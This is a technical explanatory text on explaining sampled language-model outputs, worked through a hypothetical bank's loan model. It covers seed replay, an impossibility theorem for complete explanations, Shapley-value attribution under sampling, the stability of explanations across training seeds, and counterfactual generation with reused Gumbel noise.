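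Even a rerun that matches the original output exactly has little value if whoever ran the model was free to choose the seed. A loan officer who wanted to approve an applicant could try different seeds until the model recommended approval. If each run had a 0.3 probability of recommending approval, this would take between three and four attempts on average, and the chosen run would pass every check. An auditor therefore needs to know that the seed was set before the run by a rule the bank could not influence.

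### What an exact replay leaves open

Exact replay is valuable to engineers. If the loan report contains an absurd sentence, they can produce it again as often as they like and inspect the computation at that point. An auditor can confirm that the report on file is what the model wrote. Someone who changes the bank's instructions to the model can be sure that any difference in the output comes from the change and not from the server load. (Whether the seed should stay the same when the input changes is a separate question.)

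Replaying a run with the same seed does not explain why the model recommended approval. If the bank replays the approved run 1,000 times, it will get 1,000 approvals, even though the model rejects the same application 70 per cent of the time across different seeds. The identical results show only that the replay works. To find out whether another seed would have reversed the decision, the bank has to run the model with other seeds.

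Setting the temperature to zero goes further, because it changes the system. The bank's model would write "short" every time and always reject the applicant. If the bank also used temperature zero for its real decisions, there would be no random draw to explain. But the model would then choose a token with a probability of 0.51 as reliably as one with 0.99. The texts about Feynman probably diverged at a near-tie, since rounding was enough to reverse the order of the two leading tokens. At temperature 1, the model would have chosen each about equally often. Batch-invariant kernels make the model choose the same token every time, but a new chip or software version could make it choose the other one.

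If the bank continues to sample, tests at temperature zero describe a different system from the one that assesses its customers. They may even give the opposite of the usual result. Suppose that a report begins with "Overall" with probability 0.4, and with "Despite" or "Given" with probability 0.3 each. Suppose also that "Overall" always leads to rejection, and the other two words always lead to approval. At temperature zero the model always begins with "Overall" and rejects the application, although at temperature 1 it would approve it in 60 per cent of runs.

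## Is a complete and readable explanation possible in principle?

A replay reproduces one run, but a complete explanation of the bank's model would have to cover every possible run. In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang proved that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the system performs it well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand the explanation.

Three of the four conditions are easy to satisfy together, as examples from Suzuki and Wang show. A chatbot that replies "I am an AI" to every question performs badly, but that one fact explains it completely. A program that repeats whatever the user types is also easy to explain, but its task is trivial. The source code and parameters of a capable language model explain it completely, but nobody can understand them. The remaining option is an explanation that leaves something out.

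### How the theorem measures the four conditions

The formal version of Suzuki and Wang's definition of a stochastic system adds a second program, τ, to the function f that turns the input x and the random numbers u into the output y. The computer draws the numbers one at a time, each from 0 to n − 1 with equal probability, until τ decides that the series is complete, which for a language model means that the text has ended. The probability of y is the total probability of all the series that lead to it:

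Q(y|x) = Σ n^(−|u|), summed over every complete series u for which f(u, x) = y

Here |u| is the number of draws. Suppose the bank's model drew a single digit from 0 to 9, then wrote "short" for 0 to 6 and "solid" for 7 to 9. Three one-digit series, each with probability 1/10, would then lead to approval, so Q would be 0.3.

In this framework, explaining the AI means explaining Q, its output distribution. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. "Rejection 70 per cent, approval 30 per cent" is completely faithful if the output is only the recommendation. If the output is the whole report, the program must be able to compute the probability of every possible wording from the explanation.

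Perplexity measures performance. It is 1/Q(y|x), where y is the right answer for the task, so a lower value is better. The theorem uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is in bits when the base is 2. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and the logarithm is 3 bits. If the model is almost certain to give the right answer, the logarithm is close to 0 bits.

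Kolmogorov complexity measures how complex a task is by the length of the shortest program that performs it. The complexity of producing output y from input x is written C(y|x). The string "01" repeated a million times has very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, but there is no general method for computing the complexity.

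Suzuki and Wang's argument needs only a necessary condition for human understanding, so they use shortness rather than define what people can understand. Someone who read day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading a small model's 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take seven years. The record for reciting the digits of pi from memory is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

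### The inequality and why it holds

For every input x, every output y and every completely faithful explanation e of what the system does with x, the theorem states:

−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The explanation has |e| characters, each taking at most L bits. The constant c is the same for all AI systems and all inputs. If we ignore c and the second logarithm, the perplexity in bits plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the answer. If the answer is complex, either the model gave it a low probability or the explanation is long.

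The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer:

1. Use the explanation to compute the probability of every possible answer.
2. Lay the answers side by side on a line of length 1, as in the dart picture of sampling, so that each has a piece as long as its probability.
3. Write down a point inside the piece that belongs to y, in binary digits. A piece of length 1/8 takes 3 digits and a few spare ones, and in general the number is about −log Q(y|x).
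4. Combine the explanation and these digits into one program, which rebuilds the line, finds the point and prints the answer whose piece contains it.

The shortest program for y is no longer than this one, so its length, C(y|x), is at most the combined length of the explanation and the digits. The second logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the digits begin.

### Randomness is not the same obstacle as complexity

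Three hypothetical systems each output a million zeros and ones. The first flips a fair coin a million times in every run. The second repeats a record of a million flips that someone made years ago. The third uses a pseudo-random generator that always starts from the same seed.

| System | Perplexity of its output, in bits | Complexity of its output | Shortest complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
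| Fresh flips | 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 bits | "A million fair coin flips" |
| Stored flips | 0 | About 1,000,000 bits | The record itself |
| Fixed seed | 0 | At most the generator's code and the seed | The generator's code and the seed |

Nobody could tell the first two systems apart from one output each, but a single sentence completely explains the one with fresh flips. Its perplexity already matches the complexity of the output, so the inequality requires almost nothing of the explanation. Randomness alone therefore does not make a system impossible to explain. With stored flips, the output is certain and the explanation has to supply all million bits, more than four times the memory record. The inequality requires the same for a system that gives the recorded string with 99 per cent probability.

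Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that random functions have no short and accurate explanation. This is consistent with the case of the fresh flips, because Rao defines an AI as a deterministic function. A random function is then a table filled in once by chance and never changed. For example, a loan form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows 1,048,576 different applications. If the bank decided each one in advance by coin flip, it would have a table of about a million bits, like the stored flips. If it instead flipped a coin for each new applicant, one sentence would completely explain how it decides.

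### How much the bound demands

A program can always print an answer by containing it, so the answer's complexity cannot exceed its length by more than a constant. The theorem therefore does not imply that an explanation of a single output must be much longer than the output. For an output of just "approve" or "reject", it sets no minimum length for the explanation. For a 500-word loan report, the minimum is at most about 500 words, which anyone can read in a few minutes. A parameter file containing billions of bits is an unreadable explanation, but its length does not show that every complete explanation of one output must be as long.

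The demand is usually even lower for sampled text. Even a perfect model of how people write loan reports would give any particular wording a tiny probability, because people word reports in many ways. The perplexity of a long text, measured in bits, is therefore high and accounts for much of the text's complexity. (Suzuki and Wang, unlike many researchers, do not divide perplexity by the length of the text.) The theorem applies fully only where a good system must give one complex answer almost every time.

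The bound grows when the explanation has to cover the whole system. Suzuki and Wang note that such an explanation must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, apart from a constant. Treating many questions and their answers as one long question with one long answer gives a higher bound. For example, a telephone enquiry service might cover a million subscribers whose seven-digit numbers follow no pattern. Each number has only about 23 bits, but an explanation from which one could work out all of them must contain the whole directory, which has seven million digits. An explanation of a language model that correctly answers millions of unrelated factual questions must be long for the same reason. Counting the network's internal numbers as part of the output, which the theorem allows, also raises the bound.

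However, the directory also gives reason to doubt that length prevents understanding. Suzuki and Wang regard an excessively long explanation as uninterpretable whatever its content. One objection is that a long text may be regular, but they reply that such a text would have a short equivalent. A telephone directory has no short equivalent, but people understand how the service works without reading it and can check any entry in seconds.

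Another difficulty is that the constant c depends on the program that converts explanations into probabilities, and the longer this program is, the weaker the bound becomes. A program that could interpret ordinary English prose might have to be as large as a language model. Similarly, someone who already has the directory needs only the explanation "it reads out the number in the directory". The theorem is therefore informative only about complexity well beyond what the interpreting program already contains. Everyday language tasks may be that complex, but this is a hypothesis, since nobody can compute their complexity. Suzuki and Wang support it by observing that programs did not write good text until language models became very large.

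The theorem does not rule out a complete explanation of most search algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm may take a few hundred lines of code, which together with the problem data determine the probability of every solution it could return. The definition of complete faithfulness allows any amount of time for computing these probabilities. A person still cannot follow 200,000 solutions through a run, but that is because of the number of steps, not the length of the description. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on computing time to future work.

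### How good can an incomplete explanation be?

Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume that explanations will be incomplete. Their theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations, so it does not limit how accurate a short, incomplete explanation can be.

Another of their proofs suggests that a tiny loss of accuracy can sometimes make a description much shorter. They start with a simple probability distribution over strings and move a tiny amount of probability from one string to a long, patternless one. A complete description of the new distribution must identify the patternless string, so it can be arbitrarily long. The original, simple description is still almost exactly right. A bank whose model followed the new distribution could publish the simple description, and no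 realistic number of test runs would reveal the difference.

Rao studies incomplete explanations by asking how small the error can be for an explanation of a given length. An explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, though possibly on only one application in a million. The result applies to the bank if we take the model's probability of approval as the output. For models whose output changes only gradually with the input, the length needed for a given error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose an explanation is a table that divides every input into ten ranges and gives one probability for each combination. With 3 inputs it has 1,000 entries, and with 10 inputs it has 10 billion. Halving the permitted error requires twice as many ranges per input, which means 8,000 entries for 3 inputs.

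Rao also shows that an explanation can be far simpler if it only has to hold in a limited region. The applicant needs only the few entries for people with finances like hers, so the bank can leave out how the model treats millionaires.

### Scores for parts of the input

Scores like SHAP's, known as feature attributions, are a common form of incomplete explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, examines methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are linear and complete. Linear means that if one adds two models together, their scores add up too. Complete here means only that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference case, the baseline.

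The scores need a baseline. If a model approves every applicant with probability 0.3, whatever the form contains, then no entry makes a difference and every score should be zero. But without a baseline, the scores would have to add up to 0.3. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses such a constant function to prove that these two requirements contradict each other.

Now suppose that income is the model's only input. At the baseline income of 20,000 dollars, the probability of approval is 0.1, and at the applicant's income of 40,000 dollars, it is 0.3. Completeness then fixes the score for income at 0.2. The applicant cannot learn from this score whether earning slightly more would help. In one model, the probability may keep rising above 40,000 dollars, while in another it may peak there and then fall, yet both models give income a score of 0.2.

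Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for models with many inputs, provided that the models can bend in this way, as neural networks can. Inferences from the scores about how such a model behaves may be no better than random guesses. The proof shows only that this can happen, but in their experiments the methods often did come close to guessing. They do not conclude that the goals of explanation are unachievable. Someone with a definite question, such as the effect of another 1,000 dollars, can answer it by evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs. If the model's output is sampled, each changed input has to be run many times.

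Even simple models can have this problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. For example, if a rule approves only applicants with both a steady job and savings, removing either fact turns approval into rejection, so a score of 1 seems right for each. These scores add up to 2, but removing both facts also loses only one approval. Scoring the pair as a group avoids the conflict, and *Sum-of-Parts* includes a positive result for grouped scores.

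When two features carry nearly the same information, such as salary and income tax, one trained copy of a model may rely on salary and an equally accurate copy on tax. A faithful ranking of the features then differs between the copies, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in general, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging the features' scores over many trained copies makes them stable, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of copies, but the average no longer ranks salary and tax against each other.

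Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note that guarantees for explanations of single decisions exist only for simple decision functions, and propose a framework for judging when an explanation gives any information about a complex one. Analysts who use these methods daily may find such standards too strict. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay for practitioners, calls the refusal to use imperfect methods "explainability perfectionism" and treats most of the criticisms as guidance for future research. That is a fair defence of using scores to decide what to investigate next, but it does not help the applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would improve her chances. Even agreement between several methods would be no evidence for her, because every complete method with the same baseline must give her income a score of 0.2.

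## Do importance scores for parts of the input survive repeated sampling?

The scores in these proofs divide up the model's output, which is a fixed number. When a model samples its answer, that number changes from run to run. Most research on this problem uses Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. In explainable AI, the players are the features, or parts of the input, and the winnings are the model's output. A coalition S is a set of features that stay in the input while the explainer removes the rest, and v(S) is the output for that shortened input. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

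φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in the output when i joins S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that i makes to the output when the features enter one at a time in random order.

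Suppose the bank asks its model for a yes-or-no answer about a second applicant, whose form contains only two facts, a steady job and savings. The model answers yes with probability 0.2 if the prompt contains neither fact, 0.5 with the job alone, 0.4 with the savings alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the job first raises the probability by 0.3, and adding it second raises it by 0.5, so the job's score is the average, 0.4. Adding the savings raises the probability by 0.2 or 0.4, so their score is 0.3.

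Shapley values are popular because they satisfy several axioms, three of which matter here:

- *Efficiency.* This is another name for completeness, with the empty input as the baseline. Here, 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9 − 0.2.
- *Symmetry.* Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- *Null player.* A feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero.

### One sampled answer per coalition

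A chatbot user sees "yes" or "no", not the probability 0.9. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which axioms still hold when the explainer has only these sampled answers. We can count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

The simplest program runs the model again each time the formula uses v(S). It therefore runs the model on the job alone twice, adding the output in the job's score and subtracting it in the savings' score. With a fixed output, these two terms cancel when we add the scores, which is why efficiency holds. With fresh draws, the first output may be yes and the second no. Suppose that, while the program computes the job's score, the model outputs yes for the job alone and for both facts, and no for the other two prompts. The job then scores 1. If, for the savings' score, the model outputs yes for the savings alone and for both facts, and no for the other two, the savings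 also score 1. The total is 2, although the answer can change by at most 1.

Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency with a cache. The program asks once per coalition, stores the answer and reuses it wherever the formula needs it. Shapley's proof then applies, because the stored answers are fixed numbers. But the scores now depend on which answers the program happened to store:

| | Neither | Job | Savings | Both | Score of job | Score of savings |
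|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| One set of stored answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Another set | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both sets of stored answers satisfy all three axioms, but they rank the facts in opposite order. With two features, the difference between the scores equals the difference between the answers for each fact alone. The job therefore scores higher than the savings in 30 per cent of analyses and lower in 20 per cent, and the two tie in the other half.

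The null-player axiom gives just as little protection. Naudot and colleagues prove that if adding a feature never changes the observed answers, its score is zero. Suppose a model ignores both facts on the form and answers yes with probability 0.5 every time. The stored answers still give the job a nonzero score in five analyses out of eight, on average. The axioms hold for the stored answers, but the applicant wants to know about the model. Naudot and colleagues also warn that caching may make a model look less random than it is in use.

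### What the faster versions lose

Caching also saves time, but the number of coalitions still doubles with every added feature. Naudot and colleagues compared the two full versions with two shortcuts. Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time from the full input and records the change. The sliding window computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features while keeping all the others in the prompt, moves along by one feature and repeats, then averages each feature's scores.

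| Method | Model calls for 10 features | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer at every step | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| One stored answer per coalition | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of 3 features | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the two-fact example, leave-one-out applied to the probabilities gives the job 0.5 and the savings 0.4, which add up to 0.9 instead of 0.7. The sliding window can also treat equal features differently because of their position in the prompt. Suppose a model approves anyone with a guarantor or savings, and the form lists the guarantor, the savings and the postcode in that order. With a window of two, the guarantor gets a score of 0.5. The savings get 0.5 in the first window but 0 in the second, where the guarantor is always present, so their average is 0.25. If the form listed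 the savings first, the two scores would swap.

To see how much this matters in practice, Naudot and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, lists of four to ten symptoms and asked for the likely disease. They scored each coalition by how similar in meaning its answer was to the answer for the full list, and used the version with fresh answers as their standard. Agreement with that standard was steadiest for the cached scores, less steady for the sliding window, and least steady for leave-one-out. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the two full versions and roughly linearly for the shortcuts.

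This is weak evidence that the cached scores are right, because the standard they were compared with itself came from random draws. The experiment also used a temperature of 0.2, at which a token whose logit is 1 lower than another's is less than 1 per cent as likely to be chosen. Most answers would have varied far more at temperature 1.

### Averages and probabilities

Averaging many answers per coalition makes the ranking more reliable. With one stored answer per coalition, the job's score has a standard deviation of 0.43, which is larger than the score itself. Averaging 100 answers per coalition reduces this to 0.04, but the savings would still score higher than the job in about 7 of 100 analyses because the two scores are close. With 400 answers, this would happen in about 2 of 1,000 analyses.

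Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging does not restore efficiency if the program draws 100 new answers each time it evaluates the same coalition, because two such averages still differ slightly. Storing one average per coalition solves both problems, but it takes a lot of computation for long outputs. With ten facts and 100 answers per coalition, the model has to write 102,400 answers. If each is a 500-token loan report, explaining one recommendation takes about 51 million tokens, and models that reason at length before they answer would generate many more.

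One-word answers don't require repeated sampling. The network computes the probability of "yes" before any draw, so a single pass per coalition gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, used such probabilities to study models that answer questions about images. A model may call a banana yellow because bananas usually are, even if the one in the picture is not. They combined the Shapley values of words and image regions into a measure of how strongly the text pulls the model towards the answer it would give without the image. Across nine models, accuracy was 96 per cent in the tenth of cases where this measure was lowest, and 15 per cent in the tenth where it was highest. Scores based on probabilities can therefore help predict when a model will go wrong.

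A long text also has a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a program can compute it without generating anything new. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each token of a prompt by

A = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

The method calculates the second probability by averaging over every token that could appear in that position, rather than deleting the token. Each possible token is weighted by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt. This requires the model's probabilities, which are easy to get from a model on one's own machine but often not from a commercial chat service.

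Such a score explains the exact wording of one response, which may not be what the applicant asked about. If the loan report includes her surname, and the model writes it with probability 0.9 when it is in the prompt and 0.0001 when it is not, the surname contributes about 9 to the logarithm. If her 14 months in the job raise the probability of rejection from 0.5 to 0.7, the same formula applied to the recommendation alone gives them a score of 0.34. The surname would seem far more important than her time in the job, although it has no effect on the decision. To score the recommendation, the bank would have to add up the probabilities of all reports that end in rejection. There are far too many, so it has to go back to drawing reports and averaging.

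The sampling settings can also matter. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) compares attribution methods across a grid of temperatures and other sampling settings, with three seeds. Measures of the quality of HETA's scores changed by less than 1 per cent at worst, while those of several older methods varied markedly. This stability is encouraging, but the scores for individual words could still have changed.

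### Chance in the explainer

Even when the model's probabilities are exact, the explainer can add randomness. KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, draws coalitions at random and fits the scores to the results by regression. An image can have more than a thousand tokens, and according to Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, an accurate estimate can take thousands of passes through the model. They instead trained a small network to predict the scores. It was 187 times faster, but it was trained on noisy KernelSHAP estimates.

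This kind of noise arises in the two-fact example if an explainer knows all four probabilities but tries only one random order of the facts. The job scores 0.3 and the savings 0.4 if the job enters first, but the job scores 0.5 and the savings 0.2 if the savings enter first. Both pairs add up to 0.7, so checking the total would not reveal that the ranking depends on the order. Averaging over 100 random orders reduces the standard deviation of each score to 0.01. Sampled answers are a much larger source of noise here, since 100 of them per coalition still leave a standard deviation of 0.04.

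LIME, another popular method, has the same weakness. It makes many copies of an input, each with randomly chosen words removed, then runs the model on each copy and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the words' scores. A 20-word prompt has over a million possible shortened versions, so two runs of LIME that each try a few hundred will normally produce somewhat different scores. Variants designed to be more stable include S-LIME, OptiLIME and G-LIME.

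Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models Using SMILE*, adapted this approach to generated text. Their program generates a text for each shortened prompt and measures its distance from the text for the full prompt. It then uses a statistical test to discard differences that could be due to chance. The test is a sensible precaution, but it resamples values computed from the texts already generated, so it cannot replace repeated runs of the full prompt.

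A collection of tests by DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes one for explainers that use randomness. It explains the same output of the same model several times and compares the results. Some researchers count how many explanations are identical, and others compute the variance of each feature's score. SHAP would have failed either version for the loan applicant whose main factors changed completely between two runs.

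### Chance in training

A bank that eliminated both kinds of noise would have reliable scores for one trained model, but the scores could change if it retrained the model with another seed. A group at UCLouvain in Belgium studied this by training copies of CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the output among the words. Neither this method nor the trained classifier uses random numbers, so any differences between the copies' scores must come from training.

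Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained 200 copies and kept the 100 most accurate, whose accuracies of 95.4 to 96.6 per cent did not differ significantly. For one news article that the copies classified correctly, two copies gave the highest scores to punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions, while a third gave them to words such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". The correlation between the copies' scores was about 0.15 for one short text and 0.4 for another, on a scale where identical explanations would give 1 and unrelated ones 0.

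A follow-up paper, *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Bogaert and Standaert, 2024), expressed the problem as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance between words after each word's score is averaged over all copies, so it is large when some words clearly matter more than others. The noise is the variance of a word's score between copies, averaged over the words. The ratio was about 0.25, so scores varied more with the seed than with the word. Averaging reduces the noise in proportion to the number of copies, so a ratio of 10 would take about 40 copies.

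They also tested a much simpler classifier, which uses 18 features such as the share of adjectives or first-person pronouns. Its training always ends with the same solution, so its explanations contain no such noise. The explanations also had a stronger signal. But the classifier labelled only 89 per cent of the articles correctly, compared with about 96 per cent for CamemBERT.

The signal-to-noise ratio can miss large disagreements. Suppose two copies give the four words of a text the scores 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 5, 5, and a second pair gives 1, 3, 3, 5 and 3, 1, 5, 3. Both pairs have averages of 2, 2, 4, 4, and every score is 1 away from its average, so the ratio is the same. But the first pair ranks the words identically, while the second pair's scores have a correlation of zero. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert therefore recommend correlating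 each copy's scores with the average of the others. This measure ignores differences that affect all words equally, such as the gap of 2 between the first two copies. They also suggest box plots to show the spread of each word's score.

Loncour and colleagues used this measure in their experiments with first names. Agreement was almost perfect, and shuffling the words of every sentence lowered it only slightly. It fell further, to about 0.7, for the class without the name, because the method can score only words that are present. The 0.7 compares each copy with an average. If the copies vary independently around a common average, the correlation between two individual copies is the square of 0.7, or about 0.5.

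The task made the largest difference. Copies that sorted abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics differed significantly in stability from copies that sorted French press articles into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suspect the abstracts are easier to classify because their vocabulary is more distinctive, but the two sets of texts also differed in language and length. *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour's earlier master's thesis (2025), compared the press articles with film reviews and concluded that a task's difficulty does not determine how stable the explanations are.

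People disagree about such explanations too. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 people with 100 copies of CamemBERT on ten texts. The people highlighted the words that led them to classify a text as news or opinion. Comparing only the most important word of each explanation lowered agreement in both groups, but much more sharply among the copies. An applicant told only "the main reason" therefore gets the least stable part of the explanation.

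All these results depend on the scoring method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* compares three highly accurate chest X-ray classifiers. InceptionV3's explanations were the most stable under one method of highlighting image regions, while DenseNet201's were the most stable under another. A bank that calls its model's explanations stable should therefore name the scoring method it used.

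### Reporting a score with its spread

A bank can measure the three kinds of spread separately by repeating one step while it holds the others fixed:

| Source of the spread | What to repeat | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The model's answers | The trained model and the choice of coalitions |
| Random explainer | The choice of coalitions | The trained model and its probabilities or stored averages |
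| Training | The training, with new seeds | The training data, the application and the explainer's seed |

A useful report for the second applicant would be: "At temperature 1, with 100 answers per coalition, the steady job raised the probability of a yes by 0.40 (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 0.48) and the savings by 0.30 (0.22 to 0.38), compared with a form that contained neither." It should add that the order of the two facts is uncertain, because about 7 in 100 repeat analyses would reverse it. Nobody could reproduce the figures without knowing the comparison case and the temperature. If the bank had tried only some of the coalitions, it would also have to state how many and how it chose them.

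These intervals measure only the variation between sampled answers. If the bank retrains its own classifier every month, it should also explain the same application with several retrained copies and tell the applicant which factors stay important in nearly all of them. If it rents a large language model, it can't retrain the model to measure variation between copies, so it can only name the version it tested and recompute the scores when the provider replaces that version.

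## What would a language model have answered to a different prompt?

An importance score measures how much a fact on a loan applicant's form mattered, but she may care more about what would have happened if the form had been different. Suppose the bank's model rejected her application, and she asks whether it would have approved the loan with another 10,000 dollars in her account. If the model is deterministic, the bank can find out by changing the balance and running the model again.

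If the model samples its output, the second run differs from the first in its random draws as well as in the balance. Suppose, as before, that the extra money raises the probability of approval from 30 to 55 per cent. If the second run ends in approval, that could be due to the money or to the new draws, because even the unchanged application had a 30 per cent chance. Researchers disagree about whether a proper answer must keep the original draws.

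### Keeping the original draws

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) independently proposed reusing the random noise behind the original output. Both treat a language model as a structural causal model, in which fixed functions compute each result from its causes and from separate noise variables. To find out what would have happened, one identifies the noise behind the actual result, changes the cause in question and recomputes everything with the same noise.

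Both groups use the Gumbel-max method, the sampler behind the check on providers described earlier, which adds separate noise to each token's log-probability and picks the highest total. Suppose that the loan report still turns on whether the model writes "short" or "solid", and that the program drew 0.60 for "short" and 0.90 for "solid":

| | short | solid | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual balance: probability | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
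| Logarithm plus noise | −0.36 + 0.60 = 0.24 | −1.20 + 0.90 = −0.30 | short |
| 10,000 dollars more: probability | 0.45 | 0.55 | |
| Logarithm plus the same noise | −0.80 + 0.60 = −0.20 | −0.60 + 0.90 = 0.30 | solid |

With this noise, the extra money would have turned the rejection into an approval. If the noise had instead been 1.50 for "short" and 0.20 for "solid", the model would have written "short" with or without the extra money. Across all the noise values that lead to rejection at the actual balance, the extra money would have reversed 36 per cent of the rejections.

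Chatzi and colleagues' program records the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerates the noise when needed, so it doesn't have to store a number for every token in the vocabulary. Reusing only the seed would fail if the change came partway through an answer, because the restarted program would use the generator's first numbers for a later token.

Ravfogel and colleagues can also start from a text whose noise nobody recorded. For each token in the text, their algorithm works backwards:

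1. Draw a plausible total for the token that won.
2. Draw totals for all the other tokens, but only from values below the winner's.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total, which leaves the noise.

For the rejected application, this could yield 0.24 for "short" and −0.30 for "solid", which give the noise values in the table. Many other values fit the same text, so the algorithm gives a range of possible counterfactuals instead of one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise in this way to generate alternative versions of students' writing.

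### Counterfactual stability

The Gumbel-max method has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the model drew token a, and a change in the prompt alters the probabilities from p to p′. Another token b can replace a only if the change multiplied b's probability by a larger factor than a's, that is, if p′(b)/p(b) > p′(a)/p(a).

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and it draws A. A changed prompt raises A's probability to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3. The same noise must then produce A again, because A's lead over B in log probability has grown by 0.44. With fresh noise, the model would draw B 30 per cent of the time.

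The dart method of sampling lacks this property. Suppose three tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the dart lands at 0.65, inside B's piece. A different prompt changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. B's probability has risen the most, but its piece now runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so the same dart hits C. If the program listed the tokens in the order A, C, B, every dart that hit B before would hit it again. The answer therefore depends on the order of the vocabulary, which is hard to defend.

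Ravfogel and colleagues also justify Gumbel noise by citing a classic model of human choice, published by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed value, independent noise from the same distribution is added to each value, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If there are more than two options and the choice probabilities must match the softmax probabilities, the noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution. But a sampler doesn't have to work like Thurstone's model, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice as an appeal to precedent.

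Chatzi and colleagues tested how keeping the noise affects a longer text. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds the legendary Golden Isle and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the old one after a few words. With the original noise, it repeated the next sentence and a half almost exactly, but changing only the name still led to a different ending, in which Maeve wishes for her lost love to return and he does.

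That conclusion holds for this one series of random draws, and it gets weaker as the texts diverge. The random numbers are tied to positions in the text, so a number that helped to choose a verb in the first story may help to choose a comma in the second. It therefore means little to say that the two stories had "the same luck" after their first few differences.

### A fresh run as the answer

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends the simpler procedure. To learn what the model might have answered to another prompt, run it on that prompt. In symbols:

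P\*(y\* | y, x, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

The left side is the probability that the output would have been y\* if the prompt had been x\*, given that the actual prompt x led to y. The right side is the ordinary probability of y\* for prompt x\*. The right side does not include the actual output y, so the probability is the same whether the first run ended in approval or rejection.

This follows if one represents the model as a nondeterministic causal model, in which causes determine only the probabilities of a result and no hidden noise settles the rest. An actual run then supports just one conclusion about alternatives, which is that the same causes would have had the same result. The proof applies this rule to each token:

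1. The causes of a token are all the tokens before it, including the whole prompt.
2. If the prompt changes, every token in the answer has different causes from those in the actual run.
3. The actual run therefore leaves all the probabilities for the new prompt as they were.
4. Multiplied together, they give the same probability for a complete answer as in any ordinary run.

Step 2 works because a language model uses all the text so far. By contrast, in a board game where each position depends only on the previous one and a die, a different opening move might lead back to the actual position, and the actual next move would then have to follow.

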